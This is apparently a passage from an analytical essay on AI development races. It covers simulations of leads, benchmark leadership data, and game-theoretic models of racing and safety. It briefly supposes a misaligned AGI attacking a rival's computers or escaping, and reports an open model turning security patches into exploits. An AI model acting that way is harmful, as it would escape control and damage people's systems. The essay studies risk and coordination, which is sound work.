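The number *a* is negative if imitation closes the quality gap, and positive if better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh imitation. The number *b* is the strength of learning from use, and *c* is how much extra use better quality brings. Sytsma assumes that *d* is negative, so a gap in use tends to close if nothing else affects it.

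Any lead grows if *a* is positive, and a lead can still grow if *a* is negative, provided that *b* · *c* is greater than *a* · *d*. In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.2, which means fairly rapid catching up, but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. The gap widens because *b* · *c* is 0.81 and *a* · *d* is only 0.04. In another example, in which AI progress stalls, *b* · *c* is 0.005 and *a* · *d* is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. A hardware shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later hold the follower back if the leader's higher income lets it build data centres faster.

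Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly. The table gives the share of simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
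|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The economies converged in 20% to 24% of the simulations, depending on the combination. In the remaining simulations the gap widened but didn't reach 100-fold, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made the gaps larger but hardly affected how often they widened, because in the equations whether a gap widens or narrows depends on *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, not on the size of the initial lead. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a gap that would otherwise grow endlessly could become very large but finite.

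About half of the simulations ended in 100-fold dominance, but this is not a 50% forecast, because the result depends on how often the simulations assumed self-reinforcing research. Sytsma let *a* take any value from −0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability, so about 62% of the simulations assumed it from the start. Those simulations produced 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Such a gap appeared in roughly 78% of the simulations with self-reinforcing research and in 5% of those without it. Reweighting the same simulations to give self-reinforcing research a 20% chance would lower the overall figure to about 20%.

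Even the upper limit of 0.5 rests on several guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate by the researchers Eth and Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. The calculation uses a speed-up of four, and assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of a country's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. The last guess is about the same thing Kokotajlo got wrong, and changing it could change the results considerably.

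Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader had become five times richer. The more effective policy denied the leader advanced chips and held back its hardware supply. At its strongest setting, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-reinforcing research, but in only 12% of the cases with it. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This is clearest in the cases with self-reinforcing research. In the other cases, the strongest measures worked about equally well over a range of early starting points.

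These policies hold back the leader and don't make anyone's AI safer. Sytsma assumes away alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, so every AGI in the simulations reliably does what its operators want. The results therefore don't show what would happen after a failure at A. They do suggest that B would lose its second chance slowly if economic growth were the only cause. Even with self-reinforcing research, the 100-fold gaps took about ten years to appear on average, which is plenty of time to study an accident. But a misaligned AGI could end that chance sooner by attacking B's computers, since it wouldn't have to wait for economic growth.

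### Leads in public models

Companies' actual leads are much shorter than two years, at least judging by the models they release. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* used Epoch's data to report that first place has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

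Seven weeks is a fair estimate of a company's lead if a rival's model replaces its own at the top, but the lead is longer if the company replaces its own model. Some of the 17 changes may also be noise. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, but the plausible range for each score is about ten points wide. It might be more accurate to call companies this close roughly level than to rank them first, second and third.

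Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch put their average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the period since January 2026. The second estimate also equals eight points on the index, which doesn't match four months very well. Epoch finds that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, and at that rate eight points takes more than six months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are about eight points apart.

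The lag also depends on the skill. The most recent estimates, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, are six to seven months for cyber capabilities (October 2026) and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture (September 2026). In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculated that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, although the best closed model at that time was well ahead of both. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* compared them with private tests and found that they understated it by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

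The gap between the United States and China is similar or a little larger. In a comparison that includes models from December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. Whether or not A handles a capability like this well, several other developers will have it within months, and so will anyone who downloads an open model.

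These numbers are fairly encouraging for B, C and the rest. If progress continues at about its present speed, several developers would have systems only weeks or months less advanced when the leader failed. But unless they slowed down, they would also have only weeks or months to apply the lesson before reaching the same level.

### What companies keep in-house

How much of a lead public releases hide depends on how long each company holds its models back. Suppose A finishes a model in January but doesn't release it until June. B finishes an equally good model in April and releases it in July. The public sees a one-month lead, when A was really three months ahead. More generally,

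public lead = real lead + B's release delay − A's release delay.

If both companies wait equally long before releasing a model, the gap between their release dates matches the leader's real lead, even though the public sees both models late. The gap understates the lead only if the leader waits longer. There is reason to expect this often, because a company that is comfortably ahead has less need to hurry, and one with a bigger safety margin spends longer on testing. The most careful developer can therefore be further ahead than it looks.

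Unreleased models are also hard to score on Epoch's index because Epoch AI requires results from at least four benchmarks, and outsiders can't easily test a model they can't use. For example, Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician in its data as unreleased, without a score.

In-house use matters more as AI becomes more useful for research. Suppose developer A's researchers start using a model in January, and A releases it to customers in June. If the model makes the researchers much faster, A gets five months of faster work before anyone outside can buy the same help. Once A sells the model, researchers at its rival B may be able to use it too, so selling a good research assistant could reduce the lead it created.

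### Is automated research already widening leads?

If AI were already doing enough research to let the leader pull far ahead of its competitors, we would expect companies to keep the lead for longer. Instead, publicly released models since GPT-4 have stayed on top for much less time than it did. This is decent evidence that AI research hasn't had a large effect on the leader's advantage so far, although a company could be extending its lead with models it hasn't released.

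Overall progress has become faster. Epoch AI estimates that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete, and progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Automated research could have contributed, but Epoch points to the arrival, at about the same time, of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

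The whole frontier sped up and the leader kept changing, which is much closer to Kokotajlo's corrected picture than to his original one. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had the second-longest lead on record, but it lasted only about three months, so any knowledge that only OpenAI had wasn't enough to keep o1 ahead for long.

The average open-weight lag grew from three months to four, which is weak evidence in the other direction. But a one-month change is small given how uncertain the scores are, and it could have causes unrelated to automated research.

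This could still change once AI can do most of the work. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months. In the scenarios Sytsma takes from Eth and Davidson, automation would cut the doubling time to one or two months. The next table applies the formula from the beginning of this section to the leads measured above, assuming they stay the same length.

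| Lead | Doubling every 26 weeks | Every 17 weeks | Every 8 weeks | Every 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median stay at the top) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 17 weeks (open-weight models) | 1.6 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 30 weeks (Chinese models) | 2.2 | 3.4 | 13 | 181 |

Even in the fastest case, the closest rivals would still be within a factor of about three or four, so there could still be a second chance even if the leading companies sped up considerably. Developers further back would be much worse off. A Chinese developer that is now behind by a factor of two or three could fall behind by a factor of more than a hundred, with little ability to restrain a dangerous American system.

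Kokotajlo's correction is a reason to think the right-hand columns are too pessimistic, because rivals who share in the faster progress will catch up sooner. The main worry is that automation might reduce how much they share in it. If most new ideas come from a company's own AI working on its own computers, fewer of them will reach rivals through publications and people changing jobs. How long the company keeps that AI to itself then becomes very important. During five months of exclusive use, capability grows by a factor of about 1.8 if it doubles every 26 weeks, and about 43 if it doubles every four.

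## What game theory says about racing and safety

The worked example of two developers used a fixed number *p* for each developer's chance of mishandling its AGI. But developers partly control that number through how much they test and how long they wait, and these decisions depend on what they expect their rivals to do. Game theory is the study of such decisions. A game-theoretic model describes the players, their options and what they want. It can then be solved for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody. For example, two developers might both prefer a slow race to a fast one and still race fast, because neither gains by slowing down alone.

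Nobody has measured how badly AI companies want to win or how much danger they think they are in, so the percentages below only illustrate what follows from assumed numbers. The models differ on whether greater danger makes developers more careful, and on whether letting them see what their rivals are doing helps.

### How a close race thins the safety margin

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, with all values from 0 to *µ* equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

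A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is enough to beat almost anyone if *µ* is 1 but rarely changes the winner if *µ* is 20.

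Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company can know its budget and its staff without knowing how hard AGI is to build. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s* · (1 − *e*), so the gain is *ε* · *s* · *e*/*µ*.
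- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The loss is *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so

*s* = *µ*/(*e* · *n*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* equal to 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Extra teams make each team more careless because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

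If all the teams know everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but the runner-up limits how careful it can be. Call the leader's advantage in capability *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to cut its own safety level to *s* − *Δ*, so that is what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s* · (1 − *e*). The runner-up gives up if *s* − *Δ* is no larger than *s* · (1 − *e*), so the most careful the leader can afford to be is

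*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and a leader that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. This is bad news for the hopeful argument, because the closeness that would give B a second chance also thins A's safety margin.

The teams might instead know only their own capability. A team then chooses

*s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams gamble and strong ones don't. The table gives the risk of disaster under all three assumptions, for a race in which risk-taking matters a lot and for one in which skill matters more and the teams are less hostile.

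| What teams know | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1, two teams | *µ* = 1, *e* = 1, five teams | *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5, two teams | *µ* = 6, *e* = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

Adding teams makes the race safer in one case. When *µ* is 6, *e* is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. With two teams, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, and the chance that both are that weak is 1 in 16. With five teams, a team takes risks if its capability is below 3, but the chance that all five are that weak is only 1 in 32. The winner is therefore more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. If *µ* is only 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from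 56% to 72%.

AI companies probably aren't in this fortunate position. They know roughly where their rivals stand from public benchmarks, so they are closer to the bottom row of the table, where five teams are more dangerous than two. But they can't see each other's unreleased models, so the middle row is also relevant.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any disaster ends the game for every team, and the losers of the race never build anything. In the notation used earlier, *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the model assumes that the outcome depends entirely on the first mover's conduct. We therefore can't use it to judge whether a second chance is likely, but it gives a reason to expect *m*, the first mover's chance of mishandling its system, to be higher in a close race.

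### When two firms would slow down

A team in that model chooses its safety level once and can't react to what its rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Written after Amodei's call to pace the frontier, it examines when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, nobody is in danger. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the risk generally grows the further ahead of the threshold it gets. Slowing down doesn't make a firm safe if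 its rival is above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare "racing", in which both firms always develop as fast as they can, with "pacing", in which two firms that are level at the threshold move along it together at speed *g*. Under pacing, a firm that is ahead may wait at the threshold while the other catches up. Which of the two is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make a race started at the threshold as unattractive as the actual, changing rate makes it.

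| Effective hazard | With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) · (*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) · *α* | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Racing firms gain capability faster than pacing firms by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's progress reduces the other's profit, so racing adds only (1 − *g*) · (*α* − *β*) to profit growth. When the hazard is below that amount, the firms prefer racing even to an agreement to pace. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*) · *α*, because it loses the benefit of its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. When the hazard is above (1 − *g*) · *α*, a firm does better to slow down at least briefly, even if its rival won't.

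In between, the firms have a coordination problem. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms each get 0.400 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But if a firm with a small lead waits for a rival that intends to race whatever happens, it gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it races at once. Each firm's best choice depends on whether it expects the other to show restraint in return.

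Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience all favour pacing in this model. A recoverable accident could therefore make pacing possible, though not certain, by convincing both firms that the hazard is 0.9 when they had thought it was 0.4. But a late warning may not slow anyone down. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leading firm prefers to keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue in the meantime.

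Pacing also changes how a close race affects safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a small lead forces the leader to cut its precautions. With pacing, the leader can let its rival catch up and then move forward with it at a safe speed, because the rival will see this and respond. The danger therefore depends at least as much on whether the leader expects to lose its position for good by waiting as on how close the race is.

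Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rival, and begin to produce profit and danger, only after a delay. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay before its rival reacts. With the same *α*, *β* and *g*, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is no longer than about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the longest delay that allows pacing is only about a seventh as long in the less dangerous race. A high enough hazard makes pacing possible with any delay, while a low enough hazard rules it out however short the delay. Racing remains an equilibrium in every case.

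Companies that keep their best models in-house for months therefore make it harder for everyone to slow down, even if each has a good reason to delay release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through the embedded evaluators that Amodei favours.

### Why developers might not wait even when waiting teaches them

Time spent on safety research could make each developer's AGI safer, which seems to give all of them a reason to wait. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that competition can defeat this reason almost entirely. In Tan's model two countries can each deploy an AGI at any time, and after *τ* months of safety research the chance that it is safe is

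*π* = 1 − exp(−*λτ*).

The number *λ* is the safety learning rate. If it is 0.1 a month, an AGI has a 45% chance of being safe after six months, 70% after a year and 91% after two years.

Safe AGI is worth *V* in total, and the country that deploys second gets a share *S* of it. Deployment costs *I*. An unsafe AGI does harm worth *D* to each country, whichever of them deployed it. The leader's and the follower's payoffs are

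leader: (1 − *S*) · *π* · *V* − (1 − *π*) · *D* − *I*

follower: *S* · *π* · *V* − (1 − *π*) · *D*.

A country would rather lead than follow once the leader's payoff is larger. The harm term is the same for both and cancels out, so this happens when *V* exceeds

*I*/((1 − 2*S*) · *π*).

The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect how valuable AGI must be before the countries race to deploy it. Suppose that *π* is 0.7, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. The countries race once AGI is worth more than about 14. But if the leader counts the harm it would suffer itself, deployment is worthwhile only above about 57. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because a country in it deploys an AGI that it expects to make it worse off. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region stretches from about 14 to 443.

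Learning doesn't remove the pressure to deploy first either. As safety research continues, AGI becomes more likely to work and so more attractive to deploy. In the example, the minimum value at which countries want to be the first to deploy falls from about 22 after six months of research to about 14 after twelve.

The pressure is even greater if each country thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. By deploying first, it believes it protects the world from the other country's careless AGI. This "saviour premium" is worth

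*D* · (*π* for its own AGI − *π* for the rival's).

In the example, a country that gave its own AGI a 70% chance of success and its rival's 65% would deploy first once AGI was worth about 7. If it put the rival's chance at 60%, it would deploy first even if AGI were worth nothing. The catastrophe now affects the decision, but a bigger *D* makes each country hurry more. Both countries can believe they are the safer one, though at most one can be right. Tan finds versions of this motive in the public statements of Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and xAI's founder Elon Musk.

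The cancellation depends on a questionable comparison. Tan asks whether a country would rather lead or follow when either it or its rival will deploy anyway, so holding back makes it no safer. But if its rival would also wait, the country should compare deploying now with nobody deploying, and then the size of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Nuclear deterrence works this way in Tan's own comparison, because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive.

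As Tan describes it, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, models two identical players who choose whether to cooperate on safe development before the race begins. If the advantage of being first is larger than the harm from misalignment, each player races regardless of what the other does. If the harm is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither player wants to be the one that breaks it. This result is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's argument that greater danger can make developers more careful. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. That is plausible if one side is about to deploy, but much less so when both are still a year or two away and can watch each other.

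Tan's model is not the only one of a race in which waiting has some value. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, also studies a race over time to use a risky technology, and Fudenberg and Koh note that waiting in that race allows further learning. In Tan's model, countries learn only through the passage of time, so a country that waits six months learns the same amount whether or not its rival has had a serious accident.

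This is a serious limitation when Tan discusses warning shots. Tan argues that a limited disaster won't slow the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers pay for unsafe deployment or share the prize. Otherwise it only persuades the players that *D* is large, which makes no difference or, if they have the saviour motive, speeds them up. But a warning shot could also persuade both countries that their own systems are less likely to be safe than they thought. If their estimate of *π* falls from 0.7 to 0.35, the value at which they want to deploy first rises from about 14 to 29. So by Tan's own formula, a warning shot can slow the race without changing the payoffs if it makes disaster seem more likely. The effect is still modest, since 29 is well below 57, the value at which deployment made sense for the leader before the warning shot.

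### How much the prize matters

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued without a formal model that developers have less reason to race if being first brings only a small advantage. The models strongly support this. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *µ* at 1 and five teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, cutting *e* from 1 to 0.2 lowers the risk from 80% to zero. In Tan's example, giving the second country a quarter of the prize doubles the value at which countries want to deploy first, and giving it 43% removes the incentive to deploy before it is good for the two countries together.

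Developers' beliefs about the final stage of the race matter most. A company may know that its next model will lead for only seven weeks and still think that the first AGI will lead for ever. If the rapid changes at the top of the benchmarks mean that being first is worth little, that is some comfort, but only about today's competition.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the prize. In the model, three labs pass through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research but also means more months of living with a dangerous system. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize,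 and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. The racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at a common speed chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The gap in risk has two causes. The labs compete for the prize, and each lab ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. Removing competition for the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but removing it after each lab already accounts for the danger its speed poses to the whole industry closes only 39%. Neither percentage is the true share, because the two causes reinforce each other, but their average is about 65%.

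Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose to race at that speed. The results are therefore a possible explanation for such a fast race, not a prediction of one. If the contest were half as sensitive to arriving early, the labs would take 29 months and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as sensitive, they would take less than 15 months and the risk would be 81%.

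More labs also make the race more dangerous in Gan's calculations. The risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. Gan assumes that adding a lab adds no danger if everyone keeps to the same speed, so the extra risk comes entirely from the labs' decisions to go faster. Together with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results, this suggests that competition from B and C probably makes A more likely to fail. The case with five strong, poorly informed teams is an exception, but it needs several favourable conditions at once.

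### Does it help to see what rivals are doing?

Information about rivals is usually harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model and usually helpful in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Much of the difference comes from what developers can do with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once. If they learn that a rival is close behind, they can cut their precautions, but they can't offer to slow down if the rival does. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival speed up and respond, and fear of that response persuades them to keep pacing.

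The outcome also depends on how quickly developers can see each other stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where further progress wouldn't be worth the danger even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped, there is also an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival reacted.

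Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can nevertheless make things worse if the firms don't trust each other. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. In an example using Fudenberg and Koh's numbers, an average delay of three units of time allows an equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once. If the delay falls to one unit, every equilibrium is a race to ruin. Each firm can now find out fairly quickly whether its rival has stopped, so it prefers to keep going while it checks, and if both do this, neither stops. If the delay falls to half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow almost immediately. An 8% chance is extremely low trust, but the example shows that partial transparency isn't always better than none.

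Tan expects reliable monitoring to make the race safer early on and more dangerous at the end. A leading country that can confirm its rival is years away from AGI doesn't need to hurry and can concentrate on safety. But a country that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unfinished AGI of its own, because it expects to lose everything otherwise.

Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. Each lab's research then moves all the labs forward together, so none can get ahead and they all slow down to the speed they would have chosen jointly. In practice, labs would fall well short of this because they would delay publication and keep some research private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings.

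| What developers can see | Effect | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's capability, before a single choice of safety level | More dangerous than ignorance | Armstrong and colleagues |
| A rival's in-house progress | Makes it easier to keep pacing | *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
| Whether a rival has stopped | Helps if trust is high, but can hurt if it is low | *Racing to Ruin* |
| How close a rival is to deploying | Calms the early race but can provoke a final sprint | Tan |
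| All of a rival's capability research | Removes the reason to race | Gan |

The results are less contradictory than they look because they describe different situations. Developers who have time to respond to each other can use information about their rivals to enforce restraint. A developer that faces one last decision, and expects to lose everything by coming second, is more likely to use that information to decide how many precautions it can drop. Companies in 2026 release new models every few months and can change their plans between releases, so more openness about in-house progress would probably make pacing easier now. It is much less clear that openness would have the same effect in the last weeks before AGI.

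To have a second chance, B also needs to know what went wrong at A, and none of these models include that information. B could learn something about safety from an accident report without learning how hard it has to race, because the report needn't reveal how capable A's next system is or how soon it will be ready. In practice, the two kinds of information may be hard to separate, because a detailed account of how a system escaped also reveals what the system can do.

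### A first failure that people survive

None of these five models includes a recoverable first failure that rivals learn from. In four of them, a disaster ends the game or destroys everyone's future profits, and in Tan's, the game ends as soon as one country deploys. The models are therefore useful for estimating how a race affects A's chance of failing, but they leave out the event that the hopeful argument depends on.

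In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their original speed. But the labs respond by racing faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. If B learns from A's accident how to make its AGI safer, it might likewise speed up and lose part of the benefit.

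The prospect of a second chance could also affect A before anything goes wrong. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model illustrates this. In the original model, every failure is unrecoverable. With two teams that don't know anyone's capability, *e* at 1 and *µ* at 1.6, each team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If only half of failures are unrecoverable (*u* = 0.5), the teams' choices depend on who gets the prize after a recoverable failure.

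Suppose first that A can repair its system and keep the whole prize. Winning the race is then worth 1 − *u* · (1 − *s*) to A, and a cut in safety hurts A only when the failure is unrecoverable. The gain and loss from a small cut would balance if

(1 − *u* · (1 − *s*))/*µ* = *u*/*n*.

With these numbers, the left side is larger than the right even when *s* is 0, so both teams drop every precaution and the first mover always fails. Half of its failures are unrecoverable, so making the other half survivable has raised the risk of an unrecoverable failure from 20% to 50%.

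If B takes the whole prize after a recoverable failure, A has as much reason to avoid failing as it had in the original model and less reason to hurry, because the team that comes second might still win everything. The balance is now

(*s* − (1 − *u*) · (1 − *s*))/*µ* = 1/*n*,

which gives a safety level of about 0.87. The first mover fails 13% of the time, and the risk of an unrecoverable failure is about 7%. This assumes that B then succeeds, so the real figure would be higher.

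These cases are extremes, and a real company would probably lose some customers after a serious accident and keep others. But the difference between 50% and 7% comes entirely from who profits after the accident. If A expects to be forgiven quickly, having B and C as rivals may do little to make it careful, even if they would learn a lot from its mistake.

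## Experiments that put people and language models in a race

The models above mostly assume that developers work out their best response to a rival. Real people may not, so it helps to observe how often they skip safety in a race. Two studies from 2026 used the same racing game, one with people and the other with language models.

### The game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original version. Teams race over many rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development in each. Safe development has a cost and moves a team forward one step, while unsafe development costs nothing and moves it *v* steps, where *v* is greater than 1. Every round pays a small benefit, which the teams share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. But a team that skips safety may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned, which doesn't affect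 its rivals. The chance of a setback is *r* for a team that always skips safety, half of *r* for one that skips it half the time, and zero for one that never does.

Suppose the prize is so large that nothing else matters much. Two unsafe teams finish *v* times as fast as two safe ones, so they earn *v* times as much per round, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − *r*. Both teams are therefore better off safe if

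*r* > 1 − 1/*v*.

But a team has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it chooses safety, it gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. If it skips safety, it gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much on average, and it arrives *v* times as fast. Safety then pays only if

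*r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

With *v* at 1.5, the two limits are 33% and 78%. Between these limits, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but in simulations where teams tend to copy the most successful strategies, unsafe development takes over. With five teams, the upper limit rises to 94%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. Unsafe development does much worse when the finish is so far away that teams care mainly about what they earn each round. This fits the equilibrium models, in which a smaller prize for being first also makes developers more careful.

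Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the setback wipes out the earnings of safe rivals. This hardly changed the results in a short race, because a safe team that has lost to an unsafe one has already missed the prize and has little left to lose. That is a poor description of a catastrophe that kills everyone, since the developer in second place has as much to lose as the winner.

The pattern of competition also mattered in the simulations in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020). Unsafe development became less common when a few firms had many rivals and most had only a few, but it hardly changed when every firm had the same small number of neighbouring rivals. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, so this effect probably doesn't do much to reduce unsafe development among them.

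### How people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and could see the rival's past moves, earnings and position. A safe move took the company forward one step, and an unsafe move took it forward 1.5. Every race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine rounds.

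Each player earned 1 point in a round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If they differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's points from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and only a player who had been unsafe in every round faced the maximum.

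The next table gives the average number of points for a player who makes the same choice throughout a race.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 5 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 5 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 5 | 12 |

At 10%, skipping safety earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, matching the rival is better, so the players have the same kind of coordination problem as Fudenberg and Koh's two firms. At 90%, starting safe and then copying the rival's last move is an even better reply to a rival who is always unsafe. A player who does this finishes half a step behind, runs no risk and gets about 17 points, while the winner can expect only 12.

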